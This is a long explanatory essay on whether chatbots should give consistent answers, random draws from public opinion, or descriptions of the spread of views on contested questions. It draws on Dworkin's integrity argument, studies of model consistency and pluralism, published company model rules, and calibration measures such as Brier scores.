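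The low scores may not show that a model's beliefs are inconsistent. Many users who type "explain why" want an argument for the claim, and a model can write one for each side without contradicting itself. The prompts ask why "you believe" the claim, which makes them a somewhat fairer test of belief, but a model that treats every such request as a writing task will score badly even if it would answer consistently when asked directly. Scores also depend on what the researcher varies. *VALCON* (2026) pairs two roles for each value principle and tests whether a model's values stay the same across them. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues set out to count how often a model contradicts itself when an identical query is repeated, which happens by design when answers are drawn from the spread of public opinion.

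### Dworkin's argument against checkerboard laws

The oldest reason for giving everyone the same answer is that like cases deserve like treatment. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin based an argument about this on what he called checkerboard statutes, laws that split a moral question by an arbitrary rule. Suppose half the public thinks abortion is always wrong and the other half thinks every woman should be free to have one. A legislature could match this division by banning abortion for women born in even-numbered years and allowing it for women born in odd-numbered ones. Dworkin thought the United States Constitution had once contained a real example, the compromise that counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress.

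Almost everyone immediately rejects the birth-year law, and Dworkin wanted to know why, since the usual political ideals seem to permit it. One of those ideals is fairness, which he defined as giving each person or group a roughly equal share of control over what the legislature decides. The birth-year law does well by that standard because each half of the public gets half of what it wants.

Dworkin judges justice by outcomes, specifically whether people get the liberties and resources that the best theory of justice says they should have. Each side believes that the split law causes fewer injustices than its opponents' complete victory would. Only a group that expected to win nearly every vote would have a reason based on justice to rule out all such bargains in advance.

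One objection to the law is that it treats women differently solely because of their year of birth. Dworkin replied that if we can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, justice hardly requires us to rescue none, even when luck decides who gets out. Another objection is that legislators should never vote for something they consider unjust. But that is a complaint about the legislators, and Dworkin thought people would reject the law just as firmly if a computer programmed with opinion polls had produced it without any legislator voting for the compromise. He mentioned the computer only in passing, but it closely resembles a model that draws its verdicts from polls.

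Dworkin concluded that if people condemn the law even though fairness and justice both allow it, they must be responding to a further ideal, which he called integrity. He compared this reasoning to the way astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets before anyone had seen it. Integrity requires a state to act on a single, coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. The birth-year law violates integrity because the state must endorse a principle to justify one half of the law and reject it to justify the other.

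A chatbot fits this description if it tells one user that steady power outweighs the problem of nuclear waste and tells the next user that it doesn't. Consistency in distribution, which gives every user the same odds of each answer, doesn't answer Dworkin's objection. If a legislature replaced the birth-year rule with a lottery in which every woman had the same chance of falling under the ban, the state would still be enforcing two contradictory principles.

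### Whether justice already forbids it

Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, agrees that checkerboard statutes are wrong but denies that anyone needs a new ideal to explain why. He argues that Dworkin could claim justice permits the birth-year law only by assuming that justice means minimizing the total number of injustices. A state that reasoned like this could convict an innocent person whenever doing so prevented more injustices elsewhere. Dworkin's own theory of justice rests on everyone's right to equal concern and respect. It does not allow the state to wrong one person to spare others, so on that theory justice by itself condemns the birth-year law.

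Westmoreland then considers a state that does accept the adding-up view. Its birth-year law would apply one principle, that the state should keep the number of injustices as low as possible. The state would be acting coherently, so the law would not violate integrity. On either view, then, the theory of justice determines whether the law is acceptable, and integrity adds no separate reason for or against it.

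Westmoreland argues that when justice requires the same act today as yesterday, it does so because the act is right, not because somebody did it before. By the same reasoning, repeating an answer has no value in itself, and a chatbot's poor answer to one user is no reason to give the next user the same one. A defender of stable answers can still say that when two people send an identical question on the same day, any reason that supports an answer for one supports it equally for the other.

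Someone who favours draws may reply that the reasons on a contested question do not settle it, so both yes and no are reasonable. That seems right, so a user who receives a drawn "no" has not received an unreasonable answer. But if the model also presents the cost and the waste as decisive, it is relying on considerations that it would have presented as insufficient had it drawn "yes".

### From statutes to chatbots

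Dworkin's argument for integrity was about states, and it rests largely on their use of force. According to Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, Dworkin begins by asking why law requires force to be justified by past political decisions. He concludes that force is legitimate only in a community that treats the principles behind those decisions as a basis for settling new questions. Waldron finds gaps in this argument and observes that Dworkin said less and less about integrity over the next 25 years. He also cites a 1989 essay in which Dworkin held that a government does not violate integrity by letting individuals make different choices about matters that shape the ethical climate, since those choices are not acts of government.

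Unlike the birth-year law, which takes a liberty from women on the wrong side of it, a chatbot's reply forces nobody to do anything. A user who gets a "no" about nuclear plants can ignore it or read something else. It is less convincing to defend draws by comparing the replies to newspaper columns, whose writers disagree without anyone calling the paper incoherent. Each columnist signs a column and holds the opinion in it, but the chatbot's replies all come from one company under one name, and none has an author who could defend it against the others.

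Dworkin modelled political integrity on a personal ideal. We admire people who act on their convictions and not on a whim, even if we think the convictions are mistaken. Waldron doubts that our reasons for valuing integrity in a person explain why it should matter for a state. But a company that gives advice is more like a person than a state is, so the personal ideal may be the part of Dworkin's argument that applies best to a chatbot. It supports the criticism that a chatbot that draws its verdicts at random is a capricious adviser. This criticism is milder than Dworkin's, and it does not show that the user has suffered an injustice.

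The stronger criticism applies again when a reply is used to make a decision. A welfare office might ask a model whether claimants had good reason to turn down a job, and then follow its verdict. Informed people disagree about many such cases. If the model drew its verdicts at random from the spread of public opinion, two claimants with the same facts could end up with different incomes, and how the state used its power over them would have depended on a random number. Dworkin and Westmoreland would both condemn that, for different reasons.

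### Pairs of answers that nobody holds

Drawing answers one at a time can also produce combinations that no member of the public would accept. Suppose a survey asks whether the country should build more nuclear plants and whether it should set aside land for them. Half the population says yes to both, and half says no to both. A model that matches each question separately answers yes half the time on each. If the draws are independent, half of its answer pairs will combine a yes with a no, a combination nobody in the population chose.

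| Build plants? | Set aside land? | Share of the population | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

Half of all users who ask both questions get a mixed pair. The model tells them to build plants without any land to put them on, or to reserve land for plants that the country should not build. Anybody who checked the questions one at a time would find a perfect match with public opinion, a total variation distance of 0 on each. For the pairs, the distance is

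½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

The problem grows with the number of linked questions. With five, the chance that independent draws all match is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%, so about 94% of users who asked all five would get a set of answers that nobody holds.

A developer can fix this by having the software pick one survey respondent at random for each user and answer every question as that respondent did. In the example, half of the users then hear yes twice and half hear no twice, as in the population.

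Drawing a respondent even avoids a problem that some stable answers have. Suppose everybody agrees that the country should build nuclear plants only if they are safe enough and cheap enough, but three groups of equal size disagree about the facts.

| Group | Safe enough? | Cheap enough? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
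| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that always gave the majority's answer would tell every user that the plants are safe enough and cheap enough, but that the country should not build them. Philosophers call this inconsistency the discursive dilemma. Each respondent in the table is coherent, so a model that followed any one of them would be too. A developer who wants a stable answer has to choose the answers as a set, because the majority's answers to separate questions may be inconsistent.

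The repair requires a survey in which the same people answered all the questions, but most published polls report only the totals for each. Users also ask many things no survey has covered, so the developer would have to guess what the chosen respondent would have said. Real respondents can also be confused, and a model that copied one faithfully would copy the confusion. In the study by Moore and colleagues, people's answers to related questions varied considerably, and only some of that variation is sensible, such as thinking euthanasia immoral but not wanting to outlaw it.

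### Where to make the draw

A developer who draws a respondent must also decide how long to keep using that person's answers. The software could draw a new respondent for each reply, each conversation or each user, or it could draw one respondent for everyone. The table shows the consequences when opinion splits 60/40.

| A new draw for | One user contradicted within a conversation | One user contradicted across two conversations | Two users get opposite answers | What remains arbitrary |
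|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply | 48% | 48% | 48% | The verdict in every reply |
| Each conversation | 0% | 48% | 48% | Which chat the user happens to open |
| Each user | 0% | 0% | 48% | Which respondent a user is paired with |
| Everyone at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | One draw, with a 40% chance of the minority's answer for all |

The figures for each reply apply only if earlier replies don't affect later ones. But a language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and an earlier yes makes another yes more likely. This would reduce the contradictions, but the replies would also match public opinion less closely, because the later ones would no longer be independent draws.

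If the model draws its answer once per conversation, a user can discuss nuclear power for an hour without hearing it reverse itself. But someone who raises the question in five separate conversations has a 91% chance of getting at least two conflicting answers. A user who wants a "no" to show a colleague can also exploit the randomness by opening new conversations until one appears, which takes two and a half attempts on average.

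With one draw per user, nobody sees the model contradict itself, and across a million users about 600,000 still get a yes. This keeps most of what proponents of proportional draws wanted. Of the four arrangements, it is also the closest to Dworkin's statute, with the user's account in place of the year of birth. If two neighbours find that they were given opposite advice, the company's only explanation is the draw. The arrangement also depends on recognising users, so people who don't log in would get a new draw on every visit.

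A lasting draw might also affect what people come to believe. If, as assumed earlier, a user who disagrees with a reply has a one in twenty chance of being converted by it, overall support stays at 60%, as it does under fresh draws. But each user now hears the same side every time, and after 50 rounds about 92% of those who began by disagreeing with their assigned respondent would have adopted that respondent's view. Each user's opinion would therefore depend increasingly on the random assignment, even though the overall balance stayed the same.

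Drawing one answer at random and giving it to everyone removes every contradiction, but the AI's answers no longer reflect the spread of public opinion. Always giving the majority's answer would be just as stable, without the 40% chance of giving everyone the less popular one. The single draw does keep the company from choosing the answer, although users would need some proof that the draw was honest.

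A draw for each user looks like the best of the four options for someone committed to proportional verdicts, because it spares people the contradictions they would notice most. But it doesn't reduce disagreement between users.

### Stable bias and the power to choose

A developer can't use any of these arguments to decide which answer a model should give. Moore and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, and note that models can be consistently biased against certain cultures. Gupta and colleagues likewise concede that a model can score well on their measures while prioritizing values that many people consider undesirable. For example, a chatbot would score 100 if it told every user that sweatshops are good for workers, however they asked.

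A stable bias also reaches everyone, which is why proponents of proportional draws warn about one system speaking to a whole public. The best reply is that a stable bias is easier to find. One query reveals the answer, a journalist can quote it, and the company must then defend it or change it. If answers are drawn at random, the company can say that the quoted reply was one draw among many, and a single reader can't tell whether that is true. A stable answer gives outsiders something definite to contest, but this helps only if they look and the company responds.

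Critics are also right that somebody has to choose the stable answer, and it is uncomfortable for a few employees to decide what millions of people hear about nuclear power. But drawing answers also requires choices about the reference population, the wording of the poll and the opinions to exclude. Using Gallup's question about a plant in the respondent's own area instead of a national question would change the more likely answer from yes to no. Still, someone who fixes a population in advance for all questions has less control over any one answer than someone who writes the answers. This is an advantage of draws, but it shrinks each time the developer adds a filter or a weight to keep an unwanted opinion out.

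The developer can also reduce the power at stake by choosing a stable reply that takes no side. Gupta and colleagues count a neutral stance as consistent if the model keeps to it under both framings. They also count refusing both prompts as consistent. In the first version of the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts in 15% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 2% and earned almost the same score. A model that always declines to discuss nuclear power never contradicts itself, but it doesn't help a voter who wants to understand the question.

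A reply that explains the disagreement would serve the voter better, and some developers' rules for contested questions already favour it. The arguments for stability apply to such a reply as much as to one that takes a side. The company can take responsibility for the explanation, users' beliefs do not depend on a random draw, and two people who ask the same question learn the same thing. But they don't get a recommendation, and a user who wanted one may regard the neutral reply as evasive.

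## The case for stating the spread of opinion

If six in ten people want more nuclear plants, a model can tell every user that. The answer a user gets then doesn't depend on luck, and nobody at the company has to choose a side. Every reply also includes the minority's view, whereas drawing answers in proportion to public opinion would include it in only four replies out of ten.

The usual way of scoring proportional draws gives this design no credit. Because *Sample What You Say* counts replies without a verdict as invalid, a model that told every user about the 60/40 split would be at this distance from public opinion:

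½ × (|0 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| + |1 − 0|) = 1

The model gets the worst possible score even though every reply contains the correct distribution. The score makes sense for a simulated survey respondent, who has to choose one option, but it is the wrong measure for an adviser.

### Three ways to describe a disagreement

A developer who wants the model to describe the range of views still has to decide what the description should include. The barest option is to give the arguments on each side without the number of people who accept them, which is all that Overton pluralism requires. On the nuclear question, such a reply might read:

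> Supporters of new nuclear plants value their steady power and low emissions. Opponents point to their construction cost, their waste and the risk of accidents. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much each one matters.

Poll figures would tell the reader how common each view is:

> In a national poll from spring 2025, about 60% of adults favoured more nuclear plants and about 40% did not. Supporters value steady, low-carbon power, while opponents worry about cost, waste and accidents. When asked about a plant in their own area, fewer than half of respondents were in favour.

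The developer could instead have the model grade the evidence behind each view:

> There is strong evidence that nuclear plants emit little carbon and cause far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. There is also strong evidence that several recent plants in the United States and Europe ran years late and far over budget. Whether a larger building programme would bring costs down is uncertain. Evidence alone can't settle how to weigh clean power now against waste that lasts for thousands of years, because that is a question of values.

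If support fell from 60% to 30%, only the reply with poll figures would have to change. If engineers found a much cheaper way to build reactors, the graded reply would change at once, but the poll figures would stay the same until the public heard the news. The bare list of arguments might barely change in either case, so it is easy to maintain but uninformative. A reader who sees one paragraph for each side may assume that opinion is evenly split. That guess is wrong by 10 points on the nuclear question, and would be wrong by 40 on a question that splits 90/10. Poll figures correct this mistake, but a reader may then take 60% as the probability that building the plants is right, when it is only the share of people who support building them.

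### How post-training changed Llama 2's answers

Chatbots moved towards giving a bare list of arguments some years ago, apparently as a side effect of post-training. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied this change in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They took 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and collected five replies to each from the model without post-training and five from its chat version. GPT-4 then labelled each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

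Without post-training, most of the model's replies took one side. The chat version's replies were about eleven times as long on average, and most presented both sides. Its five replies to a question also agreed with each other more often. A single chat reply therefore often combined points that a user of the earlier version would have had to ask several times to collect. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. They use "distributional" loosely to mean variety across replies, since nobody had matched the earlier version's mix of yes and no to any population.

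The researchers also used 50 open-ended questions, such as why parrots can talk, to check whether post-training had removed anything useful. When a reply from the earlier version contained a lot that the chat version had left out, GPT-4 usually rated that reply unhelpful. When given a few example answers and a summary of what to cover, the earlier version produced replies close to the chat version's. Post-training seems to have selected and combined material that the model could already produce.

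This result may not conflict with the calculation that RLHF turns a 60/40 split among raters into a 98% chance of a yes, because that calculation allows only two replies. In free text a model can also give a balanced reply, and if most raters on each side prefer balance to a flat contradiction of their own view, training will make the balanced reply more likely instead. Lake and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their largest models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and are now of historical interest. Other researchers have since made balance an explicit goal of training, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

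### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that favour describing a disagreement over settling it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to explain laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI does not ask for poll figures, and its sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives each side a paragraph without any numbers.

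OpenAI makes exceptions. The model should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. It also shouldn't avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since OpenAI considers that an agenda too. These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document that December and again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other changes, but no changes to the rules on contested questions.

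One of OpenAI's sample answers does contain a random verdict. A user says they will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate, and the model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. This permission is narrow because the user has demanded a side, the model announces the coin, and the coin gives even odds whatever the public thinks. Drawing an answer from opinion polls without telling the user would break the default of taking no stance. It would probably also conflict with OpenAI's requirement that models be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising, and with its fairness rule, under which models should apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. OpenAI illustrates that rule with two identical proofs that should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria, and a random number is no more relevant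 than a name to the merits of a proof or a power plant.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training its models, sets similar defaults: Claude should give balanced information on political questions, generally not volunteer political opinions, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Defenders of proportional draws start from the same worry.

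Anthropic's honesty rules make it hard to justify drawing an answer at random without telling the user. Under those rules, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, with no more and no less confidence than it has. A model that told one user yes and the next user no, each time as its own view, would break that rule with at least one of them. Anthropic exempts statements that both sides know are not the speaker's own view, so a random draw might be acceptable if the model disclosed it. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, and a model that said only that people disagree about nuclear power would come close to it.

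Both companies let businesses that build on their models change these defaults within limits. A business could have the model argue for one side, and perhaps draw its verdicts at random from the spread of public opinion if the business told users it was doing so.

The companies' tests of political bias don't measure whether a reader learns the spread of opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for help with the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged opposing views much less often, with Claude Opus 4.1 the highest at 46% of replies. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many prompts asked for one-sided work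 such as a persuasive essay. But a model could earn a top score for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for two users without telling either what the other side thinks. Gupta and colleagues, who also used opposing prompts, would have marked the same model down for contradicting itself.

An automated grader can also reward replies that are balanced but say little. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when grading some of the pairs, sometimes accepted a reply that only called the issue complex and noted that people have different perspectives, while the Claude grader did not.

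According to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI's own evaluation checks whether ChatGPT seems to have personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. A model that drew its verdicts at random from the spread of public opinion would do badly on the first and last of these. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. A definition matters here because a reply can cover both sides and still mislead.

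### Balance where the evidence is one-sided

Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two sides equal weight although the evidence strongly favours one. One of Lake and colleagues' questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. They would have classed a reply that argued for and against as "both", just like a balanced reply about the wage gap. The study therefore shows that post-training made Llama 2 more balanced, but not that the balance was always warranted.

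OpenAI's rule about attention doesn't fully solve this, because the public's acceptance of a claim can differ from the evidence for it. Suppose 45% of the public believes a claim that nearly all the evidence contradicts. A 400-word reply would give the claim 180 words in proportion to its acceptance, but 20 in proportion to the evidence, if the evidence warranted a 5% share. OpenAI provides no formula for choosing a number in between.

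The best answer to this objection is to separate the factual parts of a question from the parts that depend on values. A model can state plainly, from the evidence, whether nuclear plants emit much carbon, and then give both sides a full hearing on whether low emissions justify leaving waste to later generations. The reply that grades the evidence makes this separation, so it avoids false balance better than a list of arguments or a set of poll figures.

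A developer who can't be trusted to choose a verdict may not deserve much more trust to grade the evidence. Grading does give the developer somewhat less power, because a reader can look up a claim about construction costs and catch a bad grade. Drawing answers at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer would still have to judge the evidence to keep false claims out of the draw.

### Poll figures that are missing, old or persuasive

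Many of the questions people ask chatbots are unlike anything pollsters have asked. A model that describes the disagreement can leave out the figures, but a model that draws its verdict from the spread of opinion needs them or has to guess. The first model may still invent a number, so a sensible rule would allow a figure only when the model can name the poll and its date.

Readers who see the date 2020 beside Pew's figure of 43% support for nuclear plants can also tell that opinion may have changed since. If a developer had based proportional draws on that poll and never updated them, 57% of users in 2025 would have received a no, with no explanation in the reply.

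A more serious worry is that reading the figures may change people's minds. Political scientists call a shift towards the side that leads in the polls a bandwagon effect. If a few opponents of nuclear plants changed sides each time they read that most people support the plants, support would drift upwards, as it would under a model that always answers yes. Some readers may instead move towards the less popular side. But if the bandwagon effect is real, stating the shares gives up the neutrality that was the best argument for drawing answers at random.

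Leaving the shares out isn't neutral either, since it suggests an even split. A user who asks what the country should do mostly needs reasons, so a reasonable compromise is to lead with the arguments and evidence and give the shares later, or when the user asks what the public thinks or how common a view is. The order of the arguments could also sway readers, if the first one makes the stronger impression. A developer could harmlessly shuffle the order at random for each user while keeping the content the same.

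### Disputes that a model does not recognise

A model can describe a disagreement only if it recognises that there is one. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested whether four language models acknowledge disputes over factual questions whose answer depends on which authorities one accepts, such as which country a disputed territory belongs to. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, Wikipedia's volunteer-run sister database of facts. None of the models acknowledged the disputes reliably. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, hurt more often than it helped.

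The result, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, suggests that the published rules may not be enough. A model may follow an instruction to give both sides of the abortion debate and still name one country as the owner of a disputed island, because the question seems to have a factual answer. Lake and colleagues' questions were obviously controversial, so balance may have been easier for the chat model to achieve on those.

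Drawing an answer from public opinion would not help, since the model must first recognise that the question is contested. If it doesn't, users get a confident verdict that nobody chose as a policy. A developer could keep a list of known disputes, and could use it equally well to trigger a description of the spread of opinion or a random draw.

### When the model has to choose

Describing a disagreement takes space, but less than Llama 2's long replies suggest. "About 60% say yes and 40% say no" would fit on a watch screen, but the arguments for each answer would not. More positions take longer to describe. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical city, a model would have to explain three policies on car-free streets, and a user listening to a voice assistant might lose patience before the third.

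A model asked for a one-word answer can still indicate that opinion is divided by replying "disputed". A developer whose software reads the model's output can allow a third value besides yes and no, or ask for a percentage. OpenAI's rules include an example of a one-word request, about whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. OpenAI considers the answer to be clearly yes, so the example gives no guidance on contested questions.

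Some formats allow only two answers, so the model cannot give a balanced reply. Ordinary training may then again leave it siding with the majority almost every time. For simulating survey respondents, drawing answers in proportion to public opinion is clearly better, if the model can do it. The case for doing so is much weaker when a person will read the one-word answer as advice. If the model says it is tossing a coin, as in OpenAI's example, the user at least knows how little weight to give the answer.

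Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying things or booking travel, face a harder version of the problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to sign up for an electricity contract, and the two available cost the same but only one includes nuclear power. An essay on the nuclear debate wouldn't complete the task. The agent should first ask the user, whose opinion matters more here than the public's. If it can't reach the user, it can choose a contract that is easy to cancel, which fits OpenAI's principle that agents should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. If it has to guess, it should follow the majority. For a user picked at random from the public, that guess is right 60% of the time, against 52% for a proportional draw.

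When an agent makes many choices for a divided group, proportionality becomes more attractive, but it doesn't require chance. An agent inviting ten speakers to a public meeting on nuclear power, for example, can invite six supporters and four opponents. If it instead picked each speaker's side at random with 60/40 odds, it would get exactly six supporters only about 25% of the time.

Drawing an answer at random is most justified when an agent must make a single choice that can't be divided or reversed, and the people affected have equally good claims. For example, an agent assigning the last place on a training course might fairly draw lots between two equally qualified applicants. The odds should then be 50-50 because the applicants' claims are equal, even if 60% of the public preferred the first applicant.

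## How a sampled verdict differs from a stated credence

When the question is whether to build nuclear plants, "60%" can mean the share of the public that would answer yes, the probability a speaker gives to yes being true (a stated credence), or the proportion of yes answers a model gives when asked the same question many times (a sampling frequency). A model that draws its answers from public opinion sets the sampling frequency equal to the public share. That frequency doesn't express a credence, although a reader could easily mistake it for one.

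### Where the numbers come apart

Suppose a new reactor is due to open in 2035, and everyone thinks it is 60% likely to open on time. If a poll accepts only yes or no, everyone will answer yes, although nobody's credence is above 60%. Now suppose instead that 60% of people are certain the reactor will open on time and the rest are certain it won't, so 60% answer yes but nobody's credence is 60%. The average credence is 60% in both cases, but a model that matched the poll would answer yes to every user in the first case and to 60% of users in the second.

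Share and credence can differ even for an observer who knows nothing except the poll result. Imagine 100 people who judge a factual question independently, each with a 55% chance of being right, and suppose 60 of them answer yes. If yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are now

(0.55 / 0.45)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 55 to 1

so the observer should be about 98% confident. The result depends heavily on independence. Members of a real public often repeat what they heard from the same few sources, so their 60 answers may be worth only a handful of independent ones, and a widespread misconception can make the majority a poor guide. Nobody can turn a share into a credence without knowing how people came to their opinions.

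How often a model samples an answer can also differ from its credence in that answer. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises the frequency of yes from 60% to 100%, but it would be strange to conclude that the model had become certain about reactors.

Researchers use answer frequencies to estimate how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three methods: asking the model for its confidence, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading off the probability it assigns to the word "true". If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the counting method puts its confidence at about 95%. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the methods may give false results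 even if the credences exist. The counting method would mislead for a model that draws its answers from polls. If the developer made the model answer yes 60% of the time to match a survey, counting its replies would recover the survey result and reveal nothing about the model's own credence.

### Whether a value question can have a probability

A reactor's opening date is a fact that people can eventually check. Whether the country should build more reactors is partly a question of value, and philosophers disagree about whether an answer to it can have a probability. Moral realists think there is a fact about what the country ought to do, so a speaker can be 60% confident in an answer, as they could be in a date. Newberry and Ord's imaginary parliament relies on credences of this kind.

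A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. If he was right, the 60% cannot be the probability that a moral judgement is true. Some later philosophers who share his starting point have tried to treat moral confidence as the strength of an attitude such as desire. Michael Smith raised a difficulty for them in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). A person can be fairly sure that something matters enormously, or quite sure that it matters a little, and the strength of a single desire cannot represent both how sure they are and how much they think it matters.

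A chatbot that put a probability on "the country should build more plants" would therefore be taking a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute. It can avoid this by giving credences only for the factual parts of the question, such as whether a plant will stay within budget, and reporting what share of the public holds each view on the rest.

### What one draw tells a reader

Suppose a reader knows that a reply is an honest random draw from public opinion but has no idea how opinion divides. One way to represent this ignorance is to treat every share p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A yes is more probable when p is high, so after one yes, Bayes' rule changes the flat starting density to 2p. The chance that the share lies below some value x is then x². The middle 95% of the possibilities runs between the points where

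x² = 0.025, so x ≈ 0.16
x² = 0.975, so x ≈ 0.99

After a single yes, the reader can say only that the share of people who agree is probably between 16% and 99%. Before the reply, the interval was 2.5% to 97.5%, so the verdict narrowed it by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the chance that most people would answer yes from 50% to 75%. The sentence "About 60% of adults would answer yes" gives the share at once, if the figure is accurate.

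Readers get even this small gain only if they know that the reply is a random draw and which population it comes from, and they can't learn either from a bare "yes". More draws would narrow the interval further, but few people have a reason to ask a chatbot the same question twenty times.

Readers can find an error in a stated share as easily as a stable bias. If a reply includes the claim that 80% of Americans want more nuclear plants, a reader can check it against the poll. But a reader couldn't tell from a single reply that a model was sampling "yes" 80% of the time instead of 60%.

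### Scoring the answers against the truth

For a factual claim, one can compare the designs by how close they come to the truth. Suppose the claim is that the reactor will open on time, and the model correctly assigns it a probability of 0.6. The score is the squared difference between the probability that the reply expresses and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average of this score over many claims is called the Brier score, which *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare models' confidence with their accuracy.

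If a reply expresses a probability q, its expected squared error is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The 0.24 comes from the uncertainty about the reactor, and no reply can remove it. The other term penalizes a reply for expressing any probability except 0.6. Treating a plain yes as q = 1 and a plain no as q = 0 gives these results.

| How the model answers | Expected squared error | Chance that the verdict is right |
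|---|---|---|
| States 60% | 0.24 | Gives no verdict |
| Always yes | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 | 60% |
| Draws yes 60%, no 40% | 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.48 | 52% |

If a claim has probability p, stating p gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Drawing a yes-or-no verdict, with probability p of yes, gives an expected squared error of 2p(1 − p), which is double for any p.

Perhaps few readers take a plain yes to mean complete certainty. If they took it to mean 80%, and a plain no to mean 20%, the expected error would fall to 0.28 for the model that always answers yes and to about 0.33 for the model that draws its answer. Stating 60% would still give the lowest error, and drawing the highest.

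Drawing the answer at random is right less often than always saying yes. The draw comes up no 40% of the time, and the model then gives an answer with a 40% chance of being right instead of one with a 60% chance. Losing 20 percentage points on 40% of draws lowers overall accuracy by 8 points, from 60% to 52%. Switching to no would help only if the random number carried some information about the reactor. Psychologists call this mistake probability matching and have often observed it in people guessing which of two lights will flash next. If one light flashes 60% of the time, many people guess it on roughly 60% of trials, though they would be right more often if they guessed it every time.

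A group has one respectable reason to want randomly drawn answers to a factual question, which is to avoid everyone being wrong at once. If a million people rely on a model that always answers yes, there is a 40% chance that they are all misinformed. With proportional draws, about 400,000 will have the right answer even if the claim is false. Researchers choosing between two reactor designs might accept lower average accuracy for that protection. But they could get it more reliably by learning the odds and deliberately dividing themselves between the designs.

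This arithmetic cannot settle whether the country should build more plants. If there is no fact about what the country should do, "right 52% of the time" has no meaning and there is no error to minimise. The 52% and 60% also appeared earlier as the chances that a randomly chosen user hears their own view, but a user who hears the opposing view has not been misinformed. Moral realists can apply the arithmetic in principle, but they would first need a credence that building is right, which a poll does not supply. The accuracy comparison is therefore a strong argument against drawn verdicts on matters of fact. On questions of value, whether to use them depends on other arguments, including whether a drawn verdict is honest.

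### Faithful uncertainty

Researchers have a way to check whether a model's wording matches how firmly it holds to its answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, break a reply into separate assertions. For a reply with n assertions, they define

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

where the sum runs over every assertion A. The first quantity, dec(A), is decisiveness: the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, going only by the wording. "He was born in 1961" scores close to 1, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower. The second, conf(A), is the model's intrinsic confidence. To measure it, the researchers put the question to the model k more times and calculate

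conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

The study used 20 repeats and had another model judge which answers conflicted. "August 1961" and "1961" count as agreeing because they don't contradict each other. A reply gets a perfect score of 1 if the decisiveness of its wording exactly matches the consistency of the repeated answers, and it loses points for sounding too sure or too doubtful.

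Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence from 0 to 1, because models differ in how often they are confident. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. When they asked five GPT and Gemini models factual questions without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all, even when their answers varied, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged on answers they gave consistently.

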